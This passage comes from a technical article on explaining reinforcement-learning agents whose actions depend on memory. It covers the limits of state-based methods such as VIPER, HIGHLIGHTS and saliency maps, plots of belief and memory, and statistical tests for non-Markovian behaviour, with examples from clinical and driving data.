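conceivable histories. Even a small task with 10 observations, 4 actions and 10 steps has 10¹⁰ × 4⁹ of them at the last step, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. Each further step multiplies the number by 40.

In the corridor, only two histories of the successful agent lead to the junction, so two arrows are enough. But a robot that receives camera images will almost never have the same history twice, so each recorded history comes with only one action, which is too little to estimate a probability. Averaging over histories solves this problem but hides the differences between them. A plot that shows memory averages within smaller groups, such as all runs with the same sign.

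### Explanation methods with the same problem

Many methods for explaining agents also assume one entry per state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey, describes an agent as learning "a mapping from each state to an action", although it notes that many environments are not fully Markov. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews over 250 papers and likewise introduces the field with an MDP in which the agent chooses an action based on the state. A method built on this assumption can fail without warning when the agent has memory.

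**Decision trees.** One way to make a neural network readable is to train a decision tree to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a popular algorithm for this. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, VIPER runs the current tree in the environment and records the action the network, or "expert", would take in each state the tree visits. It then trains a new tree on all the collected pairs (s, π*(s)), where π* is the expert's policy.

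If the expert has memory, π*(s) is undefined. Suppose we run VIPER on the corridor, giving the tree only observations as input but letting the expert see the full history when it labels them. The expert then labels the junction "left" in 70% of cases and "right" in the rest. A tree with one action per observation can do no better than choose the more common label, so it always turns left and fails in 30% of runs.

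A common check is to measure how often the tree and the network choose the same action. In the corridor, they agree on all four forward steps and on 70% of the turns, or 94% of actions overall. If the corridor had 99 cells, they would agree on 99.7% of actions, but the tree would fail just as often. High agreement is weak evidence that a tree has captured the policy, because memory may matter at only a few steps.

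**Policy graphs.** Saulières also describes graphs that group similar states into nodes and connect the nodes with transition probabilities. If such a graph has one node for the junction, it contains a path from the sign "left" to a right turn, with a probability of 30%. The agent never takes this path. Each transition has the correct frequency, but a reader who combines several of them gets trajectories that cannot occur.

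**Summaries of important states.** A policy summary is a selection of short clips that shows a viewer how an agent behaves. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the goal as choosing the state-action pairs that best describe the policy. A well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states in which a wrong action would be costly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance as

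I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s.

At the junction, a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn 0, so the importance is 1 if Q takes the history into account. If Q depends only on the observation, the two turns are worth 0.7 and 0.3, so the importance falls to 0.4. With a 50/50 sign it falls to 0, as if the choice of turn made no difference. Estimating Q from the real agent's recorded rewards gives an importance of 0 with either sign, because the agent always turns the correct way, so both turns appear to earn 1.

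Even with the correct values, the summary can mislead. HIGHLIGHTS adds some neighbouring steps to each selected state, but a clip that starts in the second cell leaves out the sign. The entrance is unlikely to get its own clip, since the agent has no important choice there. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replacing the old clip only if the new state is more important. A left turn and a right turn at the junction start from the same observation and are equally important, so it would keep whichever came first and show the viewer an agent that turns only one way.

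**Saliency on the current frame.** A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for recurrent agents that play Atari games. They blur a small region of the newest frame, leave all earlier frames unchanged, and compute

S = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

where I₁:ₜ is the original sequence of frames, I′₁:ₜ is the sequence with the blur, and πᵤ is the vector of scores that the network converts into action probabilities.

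This works well when the relevant information is in the newest frame. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with "hint pixels" that revealed an expert's action, and the maps clearly showed that the agents relied on the hints. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one such agent and of an agent with useless hints. Without the maps, 48% thought the agent with real hints had the more robust strategy. With the maps, 26% did. But if the hints had appeared several frames before the action, blurring the newest frame would not have removed them from the agent's memory.

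The same limit affects one of Greydanus and colleagues' findings about Pong. As the ball approached, the map showed their agent responding almost only to its own paddle, and hardly at all to the ball. They attribute this to the game's predictability, which lets the agent win with a fixed series of actions. But the agent also saw the ball in earlier frames, so it could have relied on its memory of the ball's path, and a weak response to the blur doesn't rule this out. They acknowledge that memory matters and report a preliminary test of it. Other methods trace saliency back through earlier steps.

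Researchers developed LIME and SHAP to explain single predictions by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these methods are also used to explain an agent's action in a particular state. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, object that such methods do not show how an action serves the agent's long-term aim. They also list partial observability among the reasons a policy is hard to communicate.

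A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the action. If the input is only the current observation, there is no useful explanation for a left turn at the junction, because the agent observes the same thing before a right turn. The correct explanation is that the agent would have turned right if the sign had read "right" four steps earlier.

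## What can be drawn instead?

A plot can show memory if it includes something besides the current state. The simplest change is to separate runs by one earlier event, such as the text on the sign. At the other extreme, a plot can show every number in the agent's memory at every step. Plots that show more of the memory are usually harder to read, and many rely on an assumption or simplification that can mislead.

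### One map for each condition

To turn an arrow plot into a plot of memory, one picks a condition c, such as which text was on the sign, and averages separately for each of its values:

π̃(a | s, c) = μ(s, a, c) / μ(s, c)

Here μ(s, a, c) counts only the visits that happen under condition c. Each condition has its own floor plan, with the same axes as before.

The corridor needs two maps, which differ only at the junction. There, the arrow points left in 100% of runs on the "left" map and right in 100% of runs on the "right" map, replacing the misleading 70/30 split. In the key-and-door task, the condition changes during a run, so one has to sort individual visits rather than whole runs. The arrow in the middle place points left on the map for visits without the key and right on the map for visits with it.

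The maps are also a rough test of the condition. If an arrow is still split between two actions, either the agent chooses at random there or its choice depends on something that c leaves out. Sorting the corridor runs by day of the week would give a 70/30 junction on every map. An agent that obeys the sign but always turns right after bumping into a wall would still have a split arrow on the "left" map, and a third map for runs with a bump would remove the split.

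A clean split does not prove that the agent used the event. If a second sign always agreed with the first, sorting by either would give the same maps. The number of maps also grows quickly with the number of events. Four yes-or-no events need up to 16 maps, and 100 recorded runs would leave about six for each.

One can also draw each run as a line on the floor plan and colour it by an earlier event, such as which sign the agent saw. In the narrow corridor, the "left" and "right" lines lie on top of each other until the junction and then separate. In a wide corridor, if the agent keeps to the wall on the side the sign named, the lines form two bundles that separate near the entrance. The plot then shows that the agent's position carries the information from the sign, which would not be visible on a map with one arrow per cell. The lines don't show speed or waiting, however, so if the agent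 pauses after one sign, a plot of position against time is needed to show it.

We have to colour each line by something that happened before the choice. If we colour the lines by the final turn, they separate perfectly even for an agent that ignores the sign and turns at random.

### Belief plots

Sometimes the relevant history is evidence that builds up gradually rather than a single event. If the agent is uncertain about its situation, we can plot its belief instead. In the corridor, the belief about the sign is one number, the probability of "left", so it fits on a line from 0 to 1. If we label the part above 0.5 "turn left" and the part below it "turn right", the line shows the whole rule for the junction.

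With three possible states, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three are equally likely. A run is a path through the triangle, and coloured regions show which action the agent is most likely to take at each belief.

Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, developed a method called INTERPOLE that estimates such a triangle from recorded decisions. It gives each action a a point vₐ and makes an action more likely the closer its point is to the current belief b:

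π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − vₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − vₐ′‖²)

The number η sets how sharp the boundaries between regions are. For example, let the corridor agent's points be (1, 0) for turning left and (0, 1) for turning right, with η = 2. If fog hides the sign, the belief is (0.7, 0.3), at squared distances of 0.18 and 0.98 from the two points, so the agent turns left with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.83

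INTERPOLE jointly estimates these points and the rule the decision-maker uses to update the belief. That rule has the form of Bayes' rule, but its probabilities describe how the decision-maker seems to reason and may be wrong about the world.

Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to 1,737 patients in a database on Alzheimer's disease, who had visits every six months. The corners of the triangle were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. The beliefs depended on the scan results and on a cognitive test that every patient took.

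Hüyük and colleagues describe the paths of four patients. One stayed near the boundary between the two actions and got a scan at about half of the visits. Another moved from mild impairment towards dementia and got a scan at every visit. A third had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one. After a scan at the third visit, impairment was nearly certain, which the doctor could have known 12 months earlier. They found this pattern in 6.5% of patients.

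The fourth patient had a scan at every visit. The last scan hardly moved the belief, but according to the estimated update rule, a different result could have moved it a long way towards impairment. A list of tests and results would leave this out and make the scan look redundant. For 19% of all scans in the data, neither the actual result nor the alternatives seemed to make much difference.

These figures depend on how well the fitted policy describes the doctors. INTERPOLE predicted scans with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A recurrent network without a readable belief scored 0.61, so readability barely reduced performance, but neither model predicted the doctors well. A scan that looks late or unnecessary in the triangle may reflect something the model doesn't include.

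Hüyük and colleagues also surveyed nine clinicians from four countries. All nine preferred the path of beliefs to the raw list of actions and observations, and seven preferred the action regions to a reward function as a description of the policy. The survey was small and covered only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the triangle helps a clinician predict or correct a decision.

The main weakness of a belief plot is that the position of every point depends on a model of the environment. Hüyük and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated doctor who trusts a test too much and declares the patient healthy after two negative results. INTERPOLE correctly places this decision at about 90% confidence. A method that first estimates the test's true error rate and then computes beliefs from it places the same decision at about 70%. Both methods reproduce the doctor's behaviour, but they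 differ on how cautious the doctor is.

In that test, the simulated doctor did reason with beliefs over the states that INTERPOLE was given, but for a real agent someone has to choose the states. Hüyük and colleagues argue that choosing them is reasonable in medicine, where doctors think in terms of accepted disease stages, and they do not claim to recover a person's real intentions. For a robot that works from camera images, there may be no accepted list of states. Plotting beliefs over four states requires a three-dimensional figure, and plotting them over more states requires a projection.

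### Phase portraits

A phase portrait shows how memory changes, and drawing one doesn't require a model of the environment. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses such plots to study how animals and people learn from rewards. In one of its tasks, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two actions, A₁ and A₂. One earns a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the two probabilities later swap without warning. The monkey faces the same choice every time, so any systematic change in its behaviour must come from its history.

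Ji-An and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict each subject's next choice from earlier choices and outcomes. If the network has only one memory unit, its preference at trial t sums up the whole memory:

L(t) = log(P(A₁) / P(A₂))

This number, the log odds, is 0 if both actions are equally likely, positive if A₁ is more likely and negative if A₂ is. The horizontal axis of the portrait is L(t), and the vertical axis is its change by the next trial, L(t + 1) − L(t). Each trial is a point, coloured by the action and whether it earned a reward, and the points form one curve for each of the four combinations.

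An outcome moves the preference towards A₁ where its curve is above zero, towards A₂ where the curve is below zero, and not at all where the curve crosses zero. If the curve crosses from above zero to below zero, going left to right, repeating the outcome pulls the preference towards the crossing, unless the steps are large enough to overshoot it.

Suppose the curve for a rewarded A₁ is the straight line

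change = 0.3 × (2 − L)

An agent that chooses A₁ with probability 0.60 has L ≈ 0.41. If it then chooses A₁ and gets a reward, the line gives a change of about 0.48, so L rises to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. A second reward adds only 0.33 to L, which brings the probability to 0.77. With more rewards, the probability approaches 0.88, its value at L = 2. The slope of the line gives the speed of learning, here 30% of the remaining distance per trial. A curve would mean this speed depends on the current preference.

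Different ways of learning leave different patterns. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and corrects it after each outcome. A Bayesian learner infers which action is currently the better one. Ji-An and colleagues compared the portraits of both after fitting them to one monkey's choices:

| Feature of the portrait | Model-free learner | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
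| A₁ earns no reward | Smaller change than after a reward | Same effect as a reward for A₂ |
| A reward for an action the learner strongly disfavours | Large change | Small change |
| Stable points | Strong preference for either action, or indifference | Strong preference for either action |

For this monkey, the portrait of the one-unit network looked more like that of the model-free model. Unrewarded trials moved the network towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But the portrait's lines were curved, and the network had a bias towards one action, which none of the standard models included.

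Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with more than 30 existing models across the animal tasks, and the networks predicted choices better in every dataset. Two units were enough for the monkeys in this task, and four units worked best for mice in a harder one. In three tasks with human participants, networks with 5 to 20 units fitted best, although networks with two to four units still did better than existing models with the same number of memory variables.

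With two units, the preference no longer describes the whole memory, so the plot has one axis per unit and one panel per outcome, with arrows that show how that outcome moves the memory. For a monkey, the arrows showed that after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action rather than towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary model-free learner, it predicted the monkey's choices better than a version with drift towards zero and almost as well as the two-unit network. With more than two units, they replaced the plot with a regression that predicts each change from the current preferences.

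The same portraits work for artificial agents. Ji-An and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to earn rewards in a task where each action usually, but not always, leads to a particular second state. Earlier researchers had inferred from the behaviour of such agents that they plan with a model of these transitions, but this agent's portrait looked more like a Bayesian learner's. It also had several parallel lines for one outcome, where the Bayesian learner's had only one. Two trials with the same preference and outcome could therefore lead to different changes in preference, so the agent's memory held something besides its preference. A one-dimensional portrait can thus reveal that it leaves out part of the agent's memory, as a split arrow does on a map.

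A small network fitted to behaviour models the policy, but the subject may work differently inside. Two agents with the same π(a | h) would produce the same portrait even if one stored a list of past rewards and the other a running average. The number of units also depends on the amount of data. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before their networks beat the simpler models, and in some cases extra units made predictions worse because there was too little data to fit them. They reduced the requirement to 350 trials in one task by training a large network on all subjects and then training the small one to copy its probabilities. Two units may therefore be the most that the data can support, and the subject may remember more than they capture.

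A larger study suggests that people remember more than a few action values. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) recorded 862 people choosing repeatedly among four actions with slowly changing rewards. The best standard model, which updates one value per action after each reward, correctly predicted 60.6% of choices by new participants. Replacing its equations with flexible neural networks raised this only to 60.8% when the model's memory was still limited to those values and a tendency to repeat actions. A general recurrent network reached 68.3%, and a more readable model with separate memory for past rewards and past actions did equally well.

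Eckstein and colleagues plotted this model's memory as a family of curves, with the latest reward on the horizontal axis and the new value of the chosen action on the vertical axis. Each curve's colour shows the main component of the reward memory. This component changed the steepness of the curves, so the same difference in reward could have a large or small effect depending on earlier rewards. It also predicted how quickly participants responded, although the model had never received response times. This is better evidence than a good fit alone that the component corresponds to something in the participants.

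### Projections of the memory state

A trained agent's memory often has a hundred or more units, too many to plot each on its own axis. The usual solution is principal component analysis (PCA). Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that the first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. In a plot of these two components, each memory state is a point and each run is a curve. The axes are weighted sums of all the units, so they have no meaning until someone relates them to the agent's situation or behaviour.

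In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study how the memory of trained agents settles. The tasks were a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and video games from the Procgen collection, including CoinRun, Jumper and Heist. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a more recent architecture, with two very different training methods. Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row, keeping its memory each time the environment reset.

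Once an agent had learned its way around a level, the curve of its memory became a closed loop that repeated in every attempt. When Li, Wu and colleagues disturbed the memory or the environment, the curve usually left the loop briefly and then returned. A loop that attracts nearby curves is called a limit cycle.

To measure stability, they ran two copies of the system, one with a tiny disturbance, and tracked the distance δ between them over K steps:

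λ = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σₖ log(δₜ₊ₖ₊₁ / δₜ₊ₖ)

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. The sum equals the logarithm of the final distance divided by the initial one. If the distance shrinks to 1% of its initial size over 100 steps, λ is about −0.05. A negative value means that the copies come together, and a positive one that they drift apart. Over 1,000 steps, the values for trained agents were mostly below zero, while those for networks with random weights were above zero.

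Both copies include the environment as well as the memory, because each affects the other's next step. In the corridor, a plot of the memory alone has only two points, L and R, and nothing seems to happen between the sign and the junction. A floor plan alone has one path that forks for no visible reason. Plotting place on one axis and memory on the other gives two separate lines, each leading to its own turn. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore define a joint state (s, m) and draw the agent's route beside the curve of its memory.

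The joint view also explains the loops. An agent that repeats the same route receives the same series of observations each time. Suppose each memory update shrinks the distance between any two memory states to at most 0.9 times its previous value. After a route of 20 steps, at most 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the original distance remains, and after two routes at most about 1.5%. All starting points therefore approach one repeating series of memory states. Li, Wu and colleagues prove this for any contracting memory with periodic input. A loop is therefore weak evidence of anything special about how the agent solves the task, since such a memory has to settle into a loop when its input repeats.

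The position and shape of the loops are more informative than their existence. Similar routes had similar loops, and the match was much stronger in trained agents than in a random network made to produce the same actions. When Li, Wu and colleagues set only the memory directions that best matched the route and randomised the rest, agents typically reached the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only those directions removed the advantage.

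#### Structure that the projection creates or hides

A smooth curve in a PCA plot can come from the method itself. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that the principal components of a random walk are waves of different frequencies, so plotting one against another gives a regular curve with turning points even though every step was random. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) calls this problem "phantom oscillations" and adds that small shifts in time between recordings can also cause them.

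An example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how. Suppose that every unit responds to an event with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with a slightly different delay. For a small shift τ,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change. PCA can then find two components, one that resembles z and one that resembles z′, even though there is only one signal. If we plot them against each other, the curve leaves zero as the signal rises, passes its peak and comes back on the other side as the signal falls. The result is a loop, but the agent has merely reacted once to one event.

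Li, Wu and colleagues checked for such artefacts by measuring the distance between the start and end of each loop in the full memory space, before projection, and found it was about 0.00001. They had already discarded memory states that did not settle into a cycle, so the check shows that the remaining loops are real but does not show that every agent's memory loops. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or prey keep moving, the memory took much longer to settle after a disturbance. All of the tasks repeatedly sent the agent back to the start, and Li, Wu and colleagues leave open what happens in tasks without such repetition.

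Projections can also hide memory. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which may have little to do with the agent's choices. Suppose one unit in the corridor agent's memory is 0.1 after a "left" sign and −0.1 after a "right" sign, while two others track the agent's place and vary much more. The first two components show the place, and the curves for both signs overlap until the junction. The unit that decides the turn varies too little to show up in the plot. Colouring the curves by sign would not help, because the projection has already removed the difference. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026), on human movement data, notes that linear projections such as PCA also often fail to preserve curved structures.

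### Heat maps of memory over time

A heat map avoids projection by giving every memory unit its own row. Time runs from left to right, and each cell's colour shows the unit's value at that step. The corridor needs only one row, which has one colour from the sign to the junction if the sign was "left" and another if it was "right".

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents an interactive tool built around such a map. Its main example is an agent that has to collect four items in a fixed order in a 3D world based on the video game Doom. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and the run ends if it picks up the wrong item. Its memory has 128 units and a run lasts up to 525 steps, so one map can have over 67,000 cells. Negative values are shown in blue and positive ones in orange.

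The rows are initially in an arbitrary order, but users can sort them by how active the units are, how much they change, or how much their average in a chosen period differs from the rest of the run. Below the map, timelines on the same time axis show facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view. The tool also shows the agent's route, its current image and its action probabilities. Another view uses t-SNE to place similar memory states close together, so users can select a cluster and find the corresponding steps.

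Three researchers each tried the tool for 35 minutes. One of them noticed a unit that started blue, with the red armour in view, and turned orange when the green armour, the first item, came into view. He took this as a record of having seen the green armour. In another run, the unit started grey, with no armour in view. He then concluded that the unit recorded something about armour in general, and also whether the agent had collected the green one. His first explanation fitted one run perfectly, which shows how easily a reader of a heat map can settle on the wrong meaning.

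All three found the t-SNE view the most useful, and they concluded that the agent looked for one item at a time. They found the zoom hard to use, and one felt "overwhelmed at first". The evaluation was small, and the most experienced participant had designed the agent and helped develop the tool. Jaunet and colleagues treat the findings as hypotheses that need separate statistical tests.

One such test is to switch units off. In an easier Doom task, Jaunet and colleagues set the less active half of an agent's 512 memory units to zero. The agent survived for 494 steps on average instead of 504 and collected about as many health packs. Many rows in a heat map of this agent's memory therefore hardly matter to its performance. But the remaining rows may not all be necessary, and a less active unit may still matter in rare situations.

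Screen size is another limit, because beyond about 1,200 steps or 1,000 units each cell is smaller than a pixel. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with visual summaries of long games and several measures for ranking the units. Its tool also lets users change the agent's input or memory and see the effect, so they can test ideas about the agent as well as form them. Few other tools of this kind exist; the survey by Saulières lists only a handful of visual toolkits for explaining agents, and not all of them show memory.

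## Did the past matter to this action, and which part of it?

Plots can suggest that an agent acts on its history. If we can run the policy ourselves, we can also test this directly. We take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same observation, give each to the policy, and measure the distance between the two sets of action probabilities:

D(h, h′) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | h) − π(a | h′)|

D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if every action that is possible after one history is impossible after the other. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after the other, and otherwise goes right. Then D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The factor ½ is needed because any probability added to some actions is taken from others, so the sum counts each change twice.

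In the corridor, we can compare a run where the sign reads "left" with one where it reads "right". In each of the three cells, the agent goes forward in both runs, so D is 0. At the junction, it turns left in one run and right in the other, so D is 1.

One pair of histories with D above 0 proves that the policy is non-Markovian relative to the observation, but a pair with D = 0 shows only that this difference in the past had no effect at this step. For example, someone who tested the agent only in the cells would wrongly conclude that it ignores the sign. Averaging D over all steps can hide a single large value, so it is better to report the largest value and where it occurs.

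The result also depends on what counts as the state. If the two histories must end in the same full state, which includes the text on the sign, D is 0 for every pair in the corridor.

Reading the probabilities from the network is better than counting actions, because counts differ by chance. If a policy always chooses between two actions with equal probability, and we sample ten actions after each history, the measured distance averages about 0.18, although the true distance is 0.

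When observations are camera images, two histories almost never end in exactly the same one. A tester can make them match by replacing the last image of one history with the last image of the other, but the resulting history may be impossible. A large D would then be weak evidence about the agent's normal behaviour.

### Other ways to change the history

For a recurrent policy, we can pause two runs at the same observation, swap their memory states and let them continue. If we swap L and R at the junction, each agent turns the wrong way. If we swap them in the second cell, both agents still go forward, but they turn the wrong way two steps later. A swap can therefore detect information that the agent is carrying but not yet using.

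To see how far back the relevant information lies, we can also give the policy only the last few steps and compare its action probabilities with those after the full history. At the corridor's junction, a window of four observations does not include the sign. If the agent then turns left by default, the shorter history changes nothing in 70% of runs and reverses the turn in the other 30%, so the average D is 0.3.

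Shuffling the early steps tests whether their order matters. If we shuffle the sign and the three cells, the corridor agent's memory still ends up as the same letter, L or R, so its turn doesn't change. An agent that used only the first observation of each run would miss the sign whenever the shuffle moved it to a later step, so its turn could change.

### Two routes from the past to the action

An earlier event can affect an action by changing where the agent is or what it remembers. In the wide corridor example, the sign determines which wall the agent follows, and therefore which way it turns. The agent does not need to remember the sign at the junction, because it can see which wall is next to it.

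To measure the total effect of the sign, we change its text and let the run continue. The wall-following agent then walks along the other wall and turns the other way. To isolate the effect of memory, we change the sign in a recorded history but leave all later observations unchanged, including the current one. This agent still sees the same wall, so it turns the same way as before.

| Agent | D at junction if the run continues after the change | D at junction if later observations stay fixed |
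|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor, remembers the sign | 1 | 1 |
| Wide corridor, follows the wall | 1 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 |

The test with equal observations keeps the current observation fixed, so it measures only the effect of memory. The past can therefore still matter when D = 0. For example, the wall-following agent turned left because the sign read "left".

The two routes can also carry the same information. Suppose an agent remembers the sign but follows the wall when the two disagree. With later observations fixed, changing the sign has no effect on the action, even though the agent remembers it. This test makes the sign and wall disagree, which never happens in normal runs, so it can't show how the memory would affect the action if the wall were missing.

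### When only logs exist

We often have only records of what an agent did, such as when the agent is a doctor, a driver or a program that someone else owns. We then have to ask whether the history helps predict the action once we know the current state. In the corridor, we could answer this by counting left turns separately for each sign. With continuous measurements such as speed or blood sugar, no two recorded states are exactly alike, so we need a statistical model. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that continuous measurements make it much harder to test for independence, especially if the state has to include several past steps.

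Many tests ask this question about the environment instead of the policy. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test whether the next state depends on earlier steps when the current state and action are known. Their method trains two models. One predicts features of the next state from the current step, and the other predicts features of the previous step from the current step. If the process is Markov, the current step already contains everything the past can reveal about the future, so the errors of the two models should be unrelated:

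average of (forward error × backward error) ≈ 0

The features are waves of random frequencies, which lets the test detect more than simple linear relationships. The true average is 0 if either model is accurate, so the test tolerates some error in the other. The test also covers more than one step ahead. It reports a violation if any of the averages is too far from 0 to be due to chance.

To find how much history is needed, Shi and colleagues repeat the test with more steps in the state until it no longer finds a violation. They did this with eight weeks of hourly data on blood sugar, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 they concluded that four hours were enough. Of the insulin policies they then trained on the data, the one with four hours of history had the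 best estimated value, at −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. But the eight-hour policy was close, at −54.9, and there were only six patients, so the data don't firmly establish the exact number.

This test assumes that the recorded actions came from a policy that uses only the current state. It is useful for deciding what a new agent should remember, but it isn't designed to show whether the recorded agent had a memory.

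*Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the test to compare automated and human drivers following another car. The state was both cars' speeds and the distance between them, sampled once per second. The test checked whether earlier states helped predict the next one but left out the driver's action, so a driver's memory could show up as a violation of the Markov property. In one dataset, 71% of 21 automated runs and 60% of 134 human runs were consistent with the property at a threshold of 0.05. The average length of history did not differ significantly, at 1.8 seconds for automated cars and 2.1 seconds for people. In a second dataset, with a threshold of 0.01, it did differ significantly, at 1.7 seconds for automated cars and 3.2 seconds for people.

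Li, Meng and colleagues interpret the longer histories as evidence that people consider more of the past, but there are other possible explanations. If two of the 15 automated runs that passed in the first dataset had failed, the share that passed would have fallen to 62%, close to the human figure. The human runs were also longer on average, which makes a test more likely to detect a violation. The runs in the second dataset were segments of recordings from five vehicles, so they may reflect the habits of a few drivers. The next state also depends partly on the car in front, whose driver may be responding to past events too.

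### An unrecorded variable can look like memory

Suppose a screen at the junction repeats the text on the sign, and the agent turns according to the screen without remembering anything. If the logs record only "junction" at that step, they look exactly like those of an agent with memory, because the only record of the text is the sign four steps earlier. More logs of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, but covering the screen would. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) studies how to learn from logs like these, where the recorded agent's actions depend on a hidden state.

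The environment can create the same appearance. Shi and colleagues tested their method on the Tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and an agent can listen for it. Each noise comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.7. In their simulations the agent listened at every step and opened a random door at the end, so it needed no memory. The noises still depend on history. The next noise comes from the left with probability 0.64 if the last two both did, but with probability 0.5 if only the more recent one did.

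In almost all settings, the test found this dependence in more than half of the simulated datasets, at a threshold of 0.1. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's position to the state, the number of violations fell to about the number expected by chance. Adding the missing variable is the best remedy if it is available, but the analyst has to know what is missing.

Noise in a sensor can have a similar effect if it persists from one step to the next, because an earlier reading then contains information about the current error. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, uses such noise to test a score for how much history matters. A first model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then try to predict its errors, one from the current step and one from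 the current step and the two before it. If their mean squared errors are E₁ and E₂, the score is

(E₁ − E₂) / E₁

with negative values set to 0. A score of 0.42 means that the two earlier steps removed 42% of the remaining error.

In cart-pole, the score was 0.00 when the agent saw everything and 0.42 when Mysore hid both velocities. This rise matched the benefit of using history. With the velocities hidden, a policy without history earned a reward of only 43, while one that received three observations at a time reached the maximum of 500. But when the recorded actions were random, the score with hidden velocities was only 0.002, so it also depends on how the recorded actions were chosen.

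The tests with persistent noise were less successful. The score should have risen as the noise became more persistent, but it rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and training method, and fell in 8. Mysore explains that the first model can learn the pattern of the noise, which leaves no pattern for the later models to learn. A low score is therefore weak evidence that history is irrelevant.

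### Predicting decisions with more or less history

Another approach is to predict the recorded decisions themselves, giving some models more history than others. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, did this for four medical decisions:

- whether to order an MRI scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (1,605 patients, from the database that Hüyük and colleagues also used)
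- which of 8 types of therapy to choose for rheumatoid arthritis (4,391 patients)
- which of 25 treatment options to choose for sepsis in intensive care (20,932 patients)
- which of 25 treatment options to choose for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD, in intensive care (7,977 patients)

They compared eight ways of representing a patient's history. The simplest used only the current measurements or only the previous treatment. Others added summaries, such as how often a patient had received each treatment, or the details of one or two earlier visits. The last gave the complete history to a model designed for sequences. The table shows some of the results as areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first four rows come from an ordinary neural network and the last from a recurrent one.

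| Input | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.841 | 0.788 |
| Previous treatment | 0.537 | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.950 |
| Both | 0.568 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Both, plus a summary of the history | 0.658 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Complete history | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

History helps predict all four decisions, but most of the benefit comes from a small part of it. A simple summary predicts them almost as well as the complete history. For arthritis, sepsis and COPD, the previous treatment alone predicts the decision better than all current measurements together.

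The main reason is probably that doctors often continue a treatment. This doesn't show that they rely on memory, because a patient's existing treatment is part of their current situation. As with the wall in the wide corridor, the earlier decision changed the present, and the doctor can see the result. The average can also be high despite failures at the decisions where the treatment changes.

Matsson and colleagues therefore looked at the sepsis patients in more detail, comparing a simple model given only the previous treatment with a sequence model given the complete history. The simple model scored 9% to 11% lower than the sequence model among patients whose condition changed quickly, and about 7% lower among patients whose condition was more stable. The previous treatment was also a poor guide early in care but a good one later, perhaps because the patients had stabilised.

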